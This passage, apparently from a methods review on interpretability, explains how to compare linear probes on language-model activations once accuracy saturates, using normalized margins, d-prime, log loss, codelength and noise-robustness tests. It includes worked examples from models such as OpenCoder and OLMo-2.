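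Whitening extends this correction to all directions at once. It uses the covariance matrix, which records how activation values vary together, to transform the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction. Wei and colleagues' invariance result implies that an invertible transformation like this can't change whether the classes are separable, but it can greatly change the distances because it stretches directions in which the activations barely vary.

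Whitening fails when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, because the covariance matrix has no inverse. This is the case with 192 prompts in 1,152 dimensions. The researcher can still whiten only the directions in which the training points vary, but if the points are in general position, all 192 end up at equal distances from one another. Every balanced labeling then has the same maximum training margin, whether the labels record sentiment or are random. Blending the estimated covariance with equal variance in every direction avoids this, but the strength of the blend becomes another setting to report.

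The choice of unit can reverse a trend. Besides its probes, *Calibrated concept profiles* measures how strongly the neurons in a code model's feedforward modules respond to Python constructs during training. For the *for* loop, the size of the response fell from 184.5 to 143.0 and then to 96.0 over three checkpoints. Measured in units of each neuron's ordinary spread, it rose from 239.6 to 270.9 and then fell to 251.5, because the spread had also shrunk. Across 169 constructs, the raw size fell for 148 and the standardized size rose for 144. The same reversal can happen with margins, so a report should give the geometric margin and the unit as well as their ratio.

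To compare layers or checkpoints, we would start with within-class spread and use the centred RMS value as a check. If the two disagree, the classes may have moved apart relative to their own spread but not relative to the activations as a whole, or the reverse.

### Choosing a summary

Each prompt in a test set has its own margin, and the usual summaries emphasize different parts of the distribution. The table gives several of these summaries for A and B, in units of within-class spread.

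| Summary | A | B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5th percentile | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Minimum of 64 prompts (expected) | 3.7 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Minimum of 1,000 prompts (expected) | 2.8 | −0.2 | none |

The minimum margin corresponds to what an SVM maximizes, and it shows how close the probe came to its first error. But it depends on a single prompt, which might be mislabeled or oddly worded. It also falls as the test set grows, so minimums are comparable only between test sets of the same size. The median is stable, but it doesn't show whether a minority of prompts are close to the boundary. A low percentile is a compromise, although the 5th percentile of 64 prompts still depends on the three or four closest to the boundary.

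The ratio in the "A divided by B" column varies from 2 to more than 5 depending on the summary, so phrases such as "twice the margin" can mislead. Plotting the full distribution for each class is better still, because it shows differences that an overall median would hide. For example, a probe for negated sentiment might have wide margins on "not terrible" and thin ones on "not wonderful".

### Why the margins must come from held-out prompts

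Training margins are too wide, because the algorithm chose the boundary to suit those very points. Shuffled labels show how large the effect can be. Suppose the n training activations all have length R and are at right angles to one another. Random vectors in a thousand dimensions are close to this, though real activations are less so. Assign the labels by coin flip. The weight vector

w = (y₁h₁ + y₂h₂ + … + yₙhₙ)/R²

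gives every training point a score of exactly yᵢ, because each h contributes only to its own score. The length of w is √n/R, so every point has a margin of R/√n. No boundary through the origin does better, since w needs a component of size at least 1/R along each of the n perpendicular directions.

For n = 192 prompts, the margin γ is R/√192, or 0.072R, whether the labels are true, shuffled or anything else. Novikoff's bound on the number of mistakes is then (R/γ)² = n, or one per training point, as we would expect for a classifier that has to learn every point individually. A training margin is evidence of shared structure only if it clearly exceeds the margin for shuffled labels on the same activations.

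A new activation at right angles to all the training points has a score of exactly zero, so it lies on the boundary even though the training margin is 0.072R. On held-out prompts, the margins of a probe trained on shuffled labels should therefore scatter around zero, which gives a baseline for the true-label margins.

The same example shows that within-class spread must also come from held-out prompts. Every training point in a class is exactly R/√n from the boundary, so the spread along w is zero and the normalized margin is infinite, even for random labels. The RMS value and the data radius don't depend on the labels or the probe, so they can come from the training set.

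If there are too few prompts for a separate test set, cross-validation is a reasonable substitute. The researcher splits the prompts into several parts, trains a probe on all but one part and computes margins for the part left out, then repeats this for each part. Each probe has its own ‖w‖, so the researcher must convert the margins to geometric margins before pooling them. The rules about keeping templates and words together also apply to these splits.

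### Margins at the accuracy ceiling in OpenCoder-1.5B

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, the margins kept changing after accuracy levelled off. Piotr Wilam trained the probes for 164 Python constructs on OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for code. Each probe distinguishes a construct in its normal role, such as *for* at the start of a loop, from the same text in another role, such as *for* inside a comment. The probe's input is the residual stream activation at the construct's first token. Cross-validation holds out whole groups of prompts built on the same code structure.

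| Training data so far | Median accuracy | Median held-out margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 83.9 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

Probes with shuffled labels had an accuracy of 0.50 and a margin near zero throughout. The median margin rose by about 20% between the first two trained checkpoints, then fell by about 10%. These changes are too consistent to be sampling noise, because the margin rose for 128 of the 164 constructs and later fell for 149.

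It's much less clear what changed. Wilam defines the margin as a signed distance "in the probe's own units" and gives neither the probe's regularization nor the scale of the activations. The later fall could mean that the classes moved closer together relative to their spread, that all the activations shrank, or, if the figures are raw scores, that the probes had shorter weights. Consistency across constructs doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because a change in the overall scale of the activations would affect nearly all constructs in the same direction. Wilam notes that the margin starts to fall when the raw size of the neurons' response does, which would fit a change of scale. However, for the *for* loop, that size was already falling between the first two trained checkpoints.

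A rough calculation suggests that the probe's unit did change during training. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, an accuracy of 0.653 would put the class means 0.39 standard deviations from the boundary. With a margin of 3.2, one standard deviation would then be about 8 of the probe's units. At 4.19 billion tokens, an accuracy of 0.998 would correspond to 2.9 standard deviations, making one standard deviation about 5 units. Medians over 164 constructs may not fit this relationship exactly, and accuracies this close to 1 are too coarse to compare the trained checkpoints with one another.

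The published margins therefore can't establish that OpenCoder separates these constructs better at 83.9 billion tokens than at the end of training, and we can't compare a margin of 14.8 with one from another model. Wilam stored the residual-stream activations for individual prompts at all four checkpoints, so we could divide each margin by the held-out within-class spread without running the model again.

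## Scores that still differ when accuracy is perfect

Researchers can compute several standard metrics from the same held-out scores as the margin, or from a record of how quickly the probe learned. Some of these metrics stop changing once accuracy reaches 1.000, but others can still distinguish two layers with perfect accuracy, although they depend on choices that don't affect accuracy.

### AUROC reaches its ceiling no later than accuracy

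AUROC pairs every positive held-out prompt with every negative one and measures the share of pairs in which the probe gives the positive prompt the higher score. If accuracy is 1.000, every positive prompt scores above zero and every negative prompt scores below zero, so every pair is in the right order. AUROC is then exactly 1.000 and adds no information.

Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and let d′ (d-prime) be the number of standard deviations between the class means. If the boundary is halfway between the means, each mean is d′/2 from it, so

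accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2 in the same units, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Representations A and B from the margin example have class means 6 and 3 standard deviations from the boundary, so their d′ values are 12 and 6.

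| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| 3.4 | 0.955 | 0.992 |
| 6 (B) | 0.99865 | 0.99999 |
| 12 (A) | 0.999999999 | 1 minus about 10⁻¹⁷ |

AUROC is closer to its ceiling than accuracy in every row. A test with 32 positive and 32 negative prompts has 1,024 positive-negative pairs. B would put at least one pair in the wrong order in only about 1% of such tests, but it would mislabel at least one prompt in about 8%.

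The accuracy formula also shows that a perfect score sets only a lower limit on d′. With 64 correct answers out of 64, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.6%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.4. The true d′ could therefore be 6 or 12. Raising the lower limit to 6.2 takes 2,995 prompts without an error, and raising it to 12 would take about three billion.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, trained probes on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to distinguish 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions. The best probe had an accuracy of 0.9975 and an AUROC of 1.0000. Nabi then tested a version of the model that had received further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The probe directions had rotated considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.445 between old and new (1 would mean no rotation), but AUROC was still 1.00. It therefore can't show whether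 the extra training moved the two classes closer together or further apart. The normal formulas fit one of Nabi's baselines fairly well. A classifier that used only weighted word counts had an AUROC of 0.9911, which implies a d′ of 3.35 and an accuracy of 0.953, and its actual accuracy was 0.960. (This also means that vocabulary alone nearly separates the classes, so the perfect AUROC is weak evidence that the model represents reasoning as such.)

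AUROC becomes less sensitive to differences between methods well before it reaches 1.000. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 ways of combining the activations of a passage's tokens into one vector, across 17 concepts and three language models. On six concepts, including academic tone, every method had an AUROC above 0.90. The differences Agarwal considers useful come from six harder concepts with an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.90. On these, the top-ranked method beat the common practice of using the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Part of this contrast comes from the metric, since increasing d′ from 1 to 2 raises AUROC by 0.16, but increasing it from 5 to 6 raises AUROC by only 0.0002.

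Two less common metrics also stop changing once the classes are perfectly separated. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two classes' scores, and it equals 1 whenever the classes don't overlap. The overlap coefficient is the area shared by the two score distributions, so it is 0 in that case. Overlap estimates from smoothed distributions may still vary slightly, but the variation depends partly on the amount of smoothing.

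### d′ and Fisher's ratio

The idea of d′ comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can distinguish a signal from noise. The usual estimate needs only two rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to a language model's decisions about when to act, gives it as

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where H is the share of positive cases that the observer labels positive, FA is the share of negative cases that it labels positive, and z is the inverse of Φ. For a perfect probe H is 1 and FA is 0, so this estimate is infinite. A common correction replaces 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of prompts per class. With 32 prompts per class, every perfect probe then has a d′ of 4.31, whatever its margin.

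At the ceiling, d′ therefore has to come from the scores themselves:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean scores of the two classes and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses this version as its main measure of separation between activations for opposite behaviours, and relates it to how well steering works.

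When the classes are the same size, this d′ is exactly twice the mean margin in units of within-class spread, so it has no ceiling. Like the geometric margin, it doesn't depend on the length of the weights. The constant b also cancels out, so d′ can't be used to detect a boundary that lies too close to one class.

With 32 independent prompts per class, the standard error of d′ is about 1.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so 64 prompts in total are enough to tell the two apart. The error grows with d′ because the researcher must also estimate the spread.

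The link between d′ and accuracy depends on the shape of the distributions. Suppose half the prompts in each class lie 1 unit from the boundary and the other half lie 9 units away, all on the correct side. The class means are 10 units apart and the standard deviation is 4, so d′ is 2.5. The formula for normal distributions predicts an accuracy of 0.89, but the probe makes no mistakes. If every prompt instead lies about 1 unit away, with a standard deviation of 0.1, d′ rises to 20, although the far prompts have moved closer to the boundary and the near ones have barely moved. A mixture of easy and hard prompts can lower d′ in this way, so a histogram of the scores should be shown with it.

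The result also depends on the direction along which the researcher measures the scores. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* illustrates a case where two classes overlap considerably along the line between their means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. Comparisons between layers should use the same method to find the direction at each layer.

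Fisher's discriminant ratio measures the same separation on a squared scale. One common form is

J = (m₊ − m₋)² / (s₊² + s₋²) = d′²/2

This gives 72 for A and 18 for B, so a twofold difference in d′ becomes a fourfold difference in J. Some papers divide by other constants, so a report should include the formula. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that maximizes the ratio on the training prompts, so the reported ratio must be computed on held-out prompts, as with the normalized margin. If there are fewer prompts than dimensions, the covariance estimate needs regularization.

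### Log loss and usable information

Log loss depends on the probabilities that a probe assigns to the correct labels. For logistic regression, it is the logistic loss from training, computed on held-out prompts instead. In bits, it is the average of

log₂(1 + e^(−m))

where m is again the raw score multiplied by the label. Guessing with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit per prompt. The loss never reaches zero, so it can differ between two perfect probes. It responds mainly to the prompts closest to the boundary. One prompt with m = 1 costs 0.45 bits, as much as 47 prompts with m = 5.

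Log loss depends on the length of the weight vector, so longer training can lower it even if the margins don't change. Differences in activation scale can matter just as much. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report average toxicity scores of 102.52 at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 at one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, and attribute such differences to scale. Converting these averages directly into losses would give practically zero for Gemma and 0.72 bits for Llama, but this would not be evidence that Gemma separates toxicity better.

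One remedy is to rescale the activations to a common size and use the same regularization at every layer. A wider margin then produces higher scores and a lower loss.

The other standard remedy is to divide all the scores by a temperature T, chosen to minimize log loss on a separate calibration set. But if the probe also labels every calibration prompt correctly, a smaller T always lowers the loss, so T shrinks toward zero and so does the calibrated loss. Temperature calibration therefore works only if the calibration set includes prompts that the probe gets wrong.

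Usable information compares log loss with the loss of a prediction that ignores the activations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here X is the activation, Y is the label and V is the set of predictors that the researcher allows, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that a predictor in V can achieve when it is given the activation, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without the activation.

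This definition suits probing because it separates whether information is present from whether a probe can use it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a great deal of information about a label in a nonlinear form but have little that a restricted set of predictors can use. For Leung's negated sentiment, for example, Gemma's input embedding has practically no usable information for a linear probe, but layer 8 has a great deal. Xu and colleagues show that processing can increase usable information, although it can't increase ordinary mutual information.

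Because the scores are in bits, they can also be compared across tasks, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes as the main strength of the approach. The score for an individual example can be negative, which means the predictor would do better on that prompt by ignoring its input.

For two balanced classes, however, usable information can't exceed 1 bit. With ideal probabilities, B's log loss is about 0.0055 bits, so its usable information is 0.9945 bits. A's is 1 bit to eight decimal places. If the classes are perfectly separable and V contains linear probes with weights of any length, usable information is exactly 1 bit, no matter how thin the gap between the classes is.

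Limiting the length of the weights makes the metric sensitive to the margin again. If the length of w is at most 1, a prompt's score can't exceed its distance from the boundary. A prompt 3 units away then has a loss of at least 0.070 bits, and one 6 units away at least 0.004 bits. Xu and colleagues impose such a limit in their linear example, and their general guarantee for estimating usable information from samples requires bounded log probabilities. But the limit also makes the result depend on the activations' scale, so the researcher must normalize them first.

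### Codelength

Unlike the metrics so far, which describe a finished probe, codelength also takes into account how much data the probe needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) presents probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

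In the online version of the code, they agree on a training procedure and divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. Once Bob has decoded the new labels, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the last block. A label to which the current probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. For t₁ prompts in the first block and K classes, the total is

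L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the sum runs over all later prompts and each p comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks.

Suppose a researcher compares linear probes on an early and a late layer, using 64 prompts from two classes. For simplicity, assume each probe gives the same probability to the correct label of every prompt in a block.

| Prompts in block | Earlier prompts used for training | Early layer: probability | Early layer: bits | Late layer: probability | Late layer: bits |
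|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 5.90 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 5.15 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Total | | | 10.38 | | 19.51 |

The trained probes make no mistakes at either layer, and the last ones are equally confident. But the late layer's codelength is almost twice as long because its probes took longer to become confident. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the length of the uncompressed labels by the codelength to get a compression score, which makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare. Here the uncompressed labels take 64 bits, so the scores are 6.2 and 3.3. Neither layer could score above 8, because the first block takes 8 bits however good the representation is.

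Voita and Titov tested codelength on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes for parts of speech. As a control, they gave each word type a random tag. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but codelength was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits, compared with 302). By their count, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, and codelength in none.

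Codelength also distinguished two layers with nearly equal accuracy. Layer 1 scored 97.5% and layer 2 scored 97.3%, and a different random seed could reverse their order. The code for layer 2 was about 20% longer (115 kilobits compared with 96), and this order was stable across seeds. In a separate experiment, ELMo's layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy with a codelength of 192 kilobits, and a version with random weights above the embeddings reached 95.7%, but with a codelength of 294 kilobits. These results are good evidence that codelength can distinguish representations near the accuracy ceiling. However, none of the accuracies was 100%, and the probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers.

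More recent papers apply the method to language models. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study how models encode gender, because conventional probe accuracy depends heavily on the probe's settings. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses it to test whether explanations of how a model uses its context help predict the model's answers.

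Voita and Titov interpret the difference between the online codelength and the final probe's loss on the same data as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this by proving that the excess length of an online code is an upper bound on the description length of the learned parameters. An alternative, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It led to the same conclusions on ELMo, but it requires a Bayesian probe, and earlier work on images found that it often gives much looser bounds.

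Because codelength is a sum of log losses, it also depends on the length of the probe's weight vector. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code depends on the learning algorithm, although it includes no explicit penalty for the model's complexity. The length of the weight vector matters most for the earliest probes, which are trained on few prompts and can separate them perfectly. Without regularization, these probes may become extremely confident, and a single mistake in which the correct label had a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the codelength. The codelength also depends on the order of the prompts, so a researcher with a small dataset should average it over many orders.

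Random labels provide a useful check. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of the time-series forecasting model Chronos, expects a selective probe to compress the true labels but not random ones. The code for random labels can even be longer than the uncompressed labels. A probe that is 99% confident but right half the time uses 3.3 bits per prompt, compared with 1 bit without compression.

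Codelength doesn't always distinguish models better than conventional scores do. When *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) compared versions of CoVE, an older model that produces word representations, those with cross-entropies from 1.9 to 2.5 on their own training task had indistinguishable codelengths. F1, a conventional measure of classification performance, was flat over a narrower range.

### Loss against training-set size

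Codelength is a single number that depends on the size of the dataset. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) recommend plotting held-out loss against the number of training examples. The usual validation loss is one point on this curve, and codelength is approximately the area under it up to the size of the dataset.

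The curves for two representations can cross, in which case the ranking depends on where the researcher stops. With 461 examples, Whitney and colleagues found the shortest code for part-of-speech tags at ELMo's layer 0, with a total of 885 compared with 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had by far the shortest code. They propose two measures that avoid this by fixing a target loss ε in advance:

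- ε sample complexity is the smallest number of training examples at which the expected loss is ε or less.
- Surplus description length adds up the part of the loss above ε at every training-set size.

If the data run out before the loss reaches ε, both measures give a lower bound instead of a ranking. On the full part-of-speech dataset, the final losses at layers 1 and 2 were close (0.08 and 0.09), but for ε = 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 examples and layer 2 needed all 474,838. Their surplus description lengths were 2,765 and 7,070. The twofold difference in examples may be exaggerated, because ε is just above both final losses, where the curves are nearly flat, so a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in the number of examples.

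For a probe with perfect accuracy, the curve can show differences at small training sets that have disappeared at the full size. Suppose that A and B have 1,152 dimensions with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each. The probe's weights are half the difference between the class means of n training prompts, and its boundary passes through the true midpoint. If μ is the distance from each true class mean to the ideal boundary, the probe's accuracy on new prompts is about

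Φ(μ² / √(μ² + 1152/n))

The term 1152/n comes from errors in estimating the 1,152 weights.

| Training prompts | Accuracy for A (μ = 6) | Accuracy for B (μ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 69.9% |
| 16 | 99.97% | 84.1% |
| 64 | over 99.99% | 95.8% |
| 192 | over 99.99% | 99.0% |
| Unlimited | over 99.99% | 99.87% |

A reaches 97.7% accuracy with 4 training prompts, whereas B needs about 102, so a twofold difference in d′ corresponds to a 25-fold difference in training data. The researcher can plot accuracy against the number of training prompts using stored activations, since only the probe needs retraining.

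However, the curve depends on more than the margin, because a representation with fewer irrelevant directions can be easier to learn from. If B had noise in only 10 dimensions, 4 prompts would be enough for an accuracy of 99.6%, although its d′ would still be 6. The curve is also uninformative if the smallest training set already gives perfect accuracy.

### Choosing a metric

For most perfect probes, d′ is the best metric to start with, because it can be computed from the existing scores alone and has no upper limit. A training-size curve is also useful if the researcher wants to know how many labeled examples a concept requires. Log loss and codelength can add detail, but only if the researcher controls the scale of the activations and the regularization.

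| Metric | Ceiling or floor | Unit | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1, reached whenever accuracy is 1.000 | Probability | Difficulty of the test prompts |
| d′ from scores | None | Standard deviations | Variety of prompts within each class |
| Fisher's ratio | None | None (a squared ratio) | Variety of prompts within each class |
| Log loss | 0, approached but not reached | Bits per prompt | Length of the probe's weights |
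| Usable information | 1 bit for two balanced classes | Bits per prompt | Which probes the researcher allows |
| Online codelength | Cost of the first block | Total bits | Dataset size and confidence of early probes |
| ε sample complexity | Smallest training set tested | Training prompts | Choice of ε and number of noisy dimensions |
| Surplus description length | Cost before the first useful probe | Total bits | Choice of ε and confidence of early probes |

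## Adding noise to the activations until the probe fails

Researchers can also compare perfect probes by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the held-out activations and recording the critical noise, the level at which a probe's accuracy falls below a threshold. Two probes that both score 1.000 on clean activations can differ widely in critical noise. For a linear probe, however, the held-out margins entirely determine the critical noise, so it also depends on the scale of the activations.

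### The procedure

Reblitz-Richardson proposed this test in June 2026 as a way to follow a concept through a language model's training. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on clean activations and keep its weights fixed.
2. Add noise to the stored test activations. Each coordinate receives an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on the noisy activations, averaged over several draws of noise.
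4. Repeat with larger values of σ. The critical noise, σ*, is the smallest tested σ at which accuracy is below 0.6.

The threshold of 0.6 is slightly above chance for two balanced classes. The original grid had five noise levels: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. A layer whose accuracy never falls below 0.6 gets a critical noise of 10, and a layer that scores below 0.6 even without noise gets 0.1.

An older method, *Walking Noise* (2022), also adds noise at one layer at a time, but it measures how well the whole network performs its task, to predict how networks will behave on noisy analog hardware. The noise therefore passes through all the later layers, which may amplify or dampen it. In the probing version, only the probe receives the noisy activations, so the test measures how much noise the probe tolerates. The model's later layers might tolerate more or less.

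### Why critical noise depends only on the margins

Let ε be the noise added to an activation h. The probe's raw score becomes

w·(h + ε) + b = (w·h + b) + w·ε

The extra term, w·ε, is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. Multiplying the score by the label y and dividing by ‖w‖ gives the noisy margin, γ + σG, where γ is the clean margin and G is a standard normal variable. The probe is correct if this is positive, which has probability Φ(γ/σ). *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) uses the same step to show that a label with margin M flips with probability Φ(−M/σ). The expected accuracy on N held-out prompts is then

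accuracy(σ) = (1/N) × [Φ(γ₁/σ) + Φ(γ₂/σ) + … + Φ(γ_N/σ)]

A researcher who has the margins can calculate this for any σ without drawing any noise.

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. In 1,152 dimensions, noise with σ = 1 has a typical length of 34, but only its component along w affects the score, and that component has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, σ becomes the standard deviation of the noise along w. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the general result that the amount of Gaussian noise a linear classifier tolerates at a single point is proportional to the point's distance from the boundary, with a factor for how much of the noise lies along w.

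The threshold determines which part of the margin distribution most affects the critical noise. When σ is much larger than the margins, Φ(γ/σ) is close to 0.5 + 0.4γ/σ, so accuracy is about 0.5 plus 0.4 times the mean margin divided by σ. Accuracy therefore falls to 0.6 when σ is about four times the mean margin. At such a low threshold, a minority of prompts near the boundary has almost no effect on the critical noise. Suppose one probe has every prompt 5 units from the boundary, and another has half its prompts at 1 unit and half at 9. Their critical noise is 19.7 and 19.3 with a threshold of 0.6, but 3.0 and 0.8 with a threshold of 0.95.

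Redundancy also affects the result only through the margin. Suppose a concept adds a to each of k coordinates when a prompt is positive and subtracts a when it is negative. A probe with a weight of 1 on each of these coordinates gives a positive prompt a score of ka. Its weight vector has length √k, so the margin is ka/√k = a√k. A concept of strength 0.3 on 100 coordinates has a margin of 3, the same as a concept of strength 3 on one coordinate, and the two probes have the same accuracy at every noise level.

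Reblitz-Richardson describes critical noise as sensitive to both margin and redundancy, and acknowledges that it can't separate their contributions. Setting one of the relevant coordinates to zero can separate them, because this removes 1% of the margin for the concept with 100 coordinates and all of it for the concept with a single coordinate.

### How a coarse grid brings the ceiling back

In representations A and B from the earlier example, the class means lie 6 and 3 units from the boundary, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Noise increases the standard deviation along w to √(1 + σ²), so the accuracy is Φ(6/√(1 + σ²)) for A and Φ(3/√(1 + σ²)) for B.

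| σ | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 0.99999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.927 | 0.767 |
| 10 | 0.725 | 0.617 |
| 30 | 0.579 | 0.540 |

The accuracies of A and B differ by less than 0.2 percentage points without noise and by 16 points at σ = 4. The critical noise, calculated as the σ at which accuracy is exactly 0.6, is 23.7 for A and 11.8 for B.

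The original grid doesn't capture this difference. Both probes are still above 0.6 at σ = 10, so both get a critical noise of 10. Adding levels of 30 and 100 doesn't help, because both probes fall below 0.6 between 10 and 30, so both get 30. The noise test was supposed to replace a metric that gives A and B the same score, but it also gives them the same score on either grid. The extended grid can also exaggerate a small difference. Two layers with true values of 9.9 and 10.1 would get 10 and 30.

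The randomness of the noise adds further error when the accuracy crosses the threshold near a grid point. B's expected accuracy at σ = 10 is only 0.017 above the threshold of 0.6. With 96 test prompts and one draw of noise, the measured accuracy would fall below the threshold about a third of the time, and B's critical noise on the extended grid would then be 10 instead of 30. With ten draws, this would happen about one time in eight.

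Error bars may not reveal the problem. If a probe stays well above 0.6 at the highest noise level, the bootstrap interval for its critical noise has zero width, just as the interval for a perfect accuracy does. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a similar case with GPT-OSS-20B. A statistic about the model's refusals was exactly 1.0 with a zero-width interval, because one of the two conditions was at its ceiling and none of its seven cases changed. With a graded series of interventions instead, six of ten cases changed.

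A linear probe doesn't require a grid. For a perfect probe, the accuracy formula decreases steadily as σ grows, so a simple numerical search finds the exact critical noise. For other classifiers, the researcher can fit a smooth curve to the measured accuracies. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the midpoint noise level, the σ at which such a curve has fallen halfway. For a perfect two-way probe, halfway between 1.0 and chance is 0.75, so the midpoints are 8.8 for A and 4.3 for B.

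Even exact values of the critical noise depend on how well the probe found the concept's direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) applies the noise test to probes for six kinds of moral content, each trained on 64 texts in 2,048 dimensions. It warns that the probe's direction may be noisy in this setting even if accuracy is good. If we train probes for A and B on 64 prompts in 1,152 noisy dimensions by taking the difference between the class means, A's mean margin falls from 6 to 4.9 and B's from 3 to 1.7. The critical noise falls to 19.3 for A and 6.8 for B. The ratio of A to B grows from 2.0 to 2.9, although the representations haven't changed. Comparisons should therefore use the same number of training prompts.

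### Activation scale in OLMo-2 1B

Reblitz-Richardson applied the test to OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training checkpoints. The experiment used 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens). At each layer, a probe distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". There were 240 such pairs, 48 of them held out. The noise levels went up to 100, with ten draws at each. The table gives averages over all layers, followed by critical noise for three bands of layers.

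| Training step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Accuracy stays near 0.95 from step 4,000 onwards, but critical noise falls from 18.3 to 4.7. Taken at face value, the critical noise measurements mean that the concept became four times easier to disrupt over this period, and that it was much harder to disrupt in the late layers than in the early ones.

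Most of this comes from the scale of the activations. Their RMS value grows about eightfold with depth, from roughly 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones, so noise of a given size disturbs an early layer much more. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test after rescaling each layer's activations to an RMS value of 1 at every checkpoint and retraining the probes. This expresses noise in the same RMS unit used for margins. The ratio of late to early critical noise then stayed near 2 throughout, whereas before rescaling it had been 14.7 at step 10,000 and 7.1 at step 36,000. Mean critical noise after rescaling went from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. For a probe of a composed moral concept, critical noise also fell steeply in raw units but did not fall after rescaling.

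The raw and normalized results together imply that the activations shrank during training. The raw mean divided by the normalized mean is about 1.3 at step 4,000 and 0.3 at step 36,000. The grid makes these figures rough, but they fit a roughly fourfold drop in scale, which is enough to explain the whole decline.

The grid also limits what we can conclude from smaller changes. The averages in the table fit bands of five, six and five layers. With five late layers, four at 30 and one at 100 would give the late-layer average of 44.0, so the rise from 30.0 to 44.0 could come from a single layer moving up one grid level. One layer moving from 10 to 30 would add 1.25 to the mean over 16 layers. That is about as much as the whole change in the normalized mean, so it's reasonable to call that trend flat.

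A normalized critical noise of 15 may seem implausibly high, since the noise in each coordinate is 15 times the typical activation value. But the probe combines 2,048 coordinates. Dividing by four gives a mean margin of at most about 3.8 RMS units, whereas a typical activation is 45 RMS units long. The classes thus lie no more than about 8% of an activation's length from the boundary on average. ("At most" because the grid rounds critical noise up, except for layers that exceed its maximum.)

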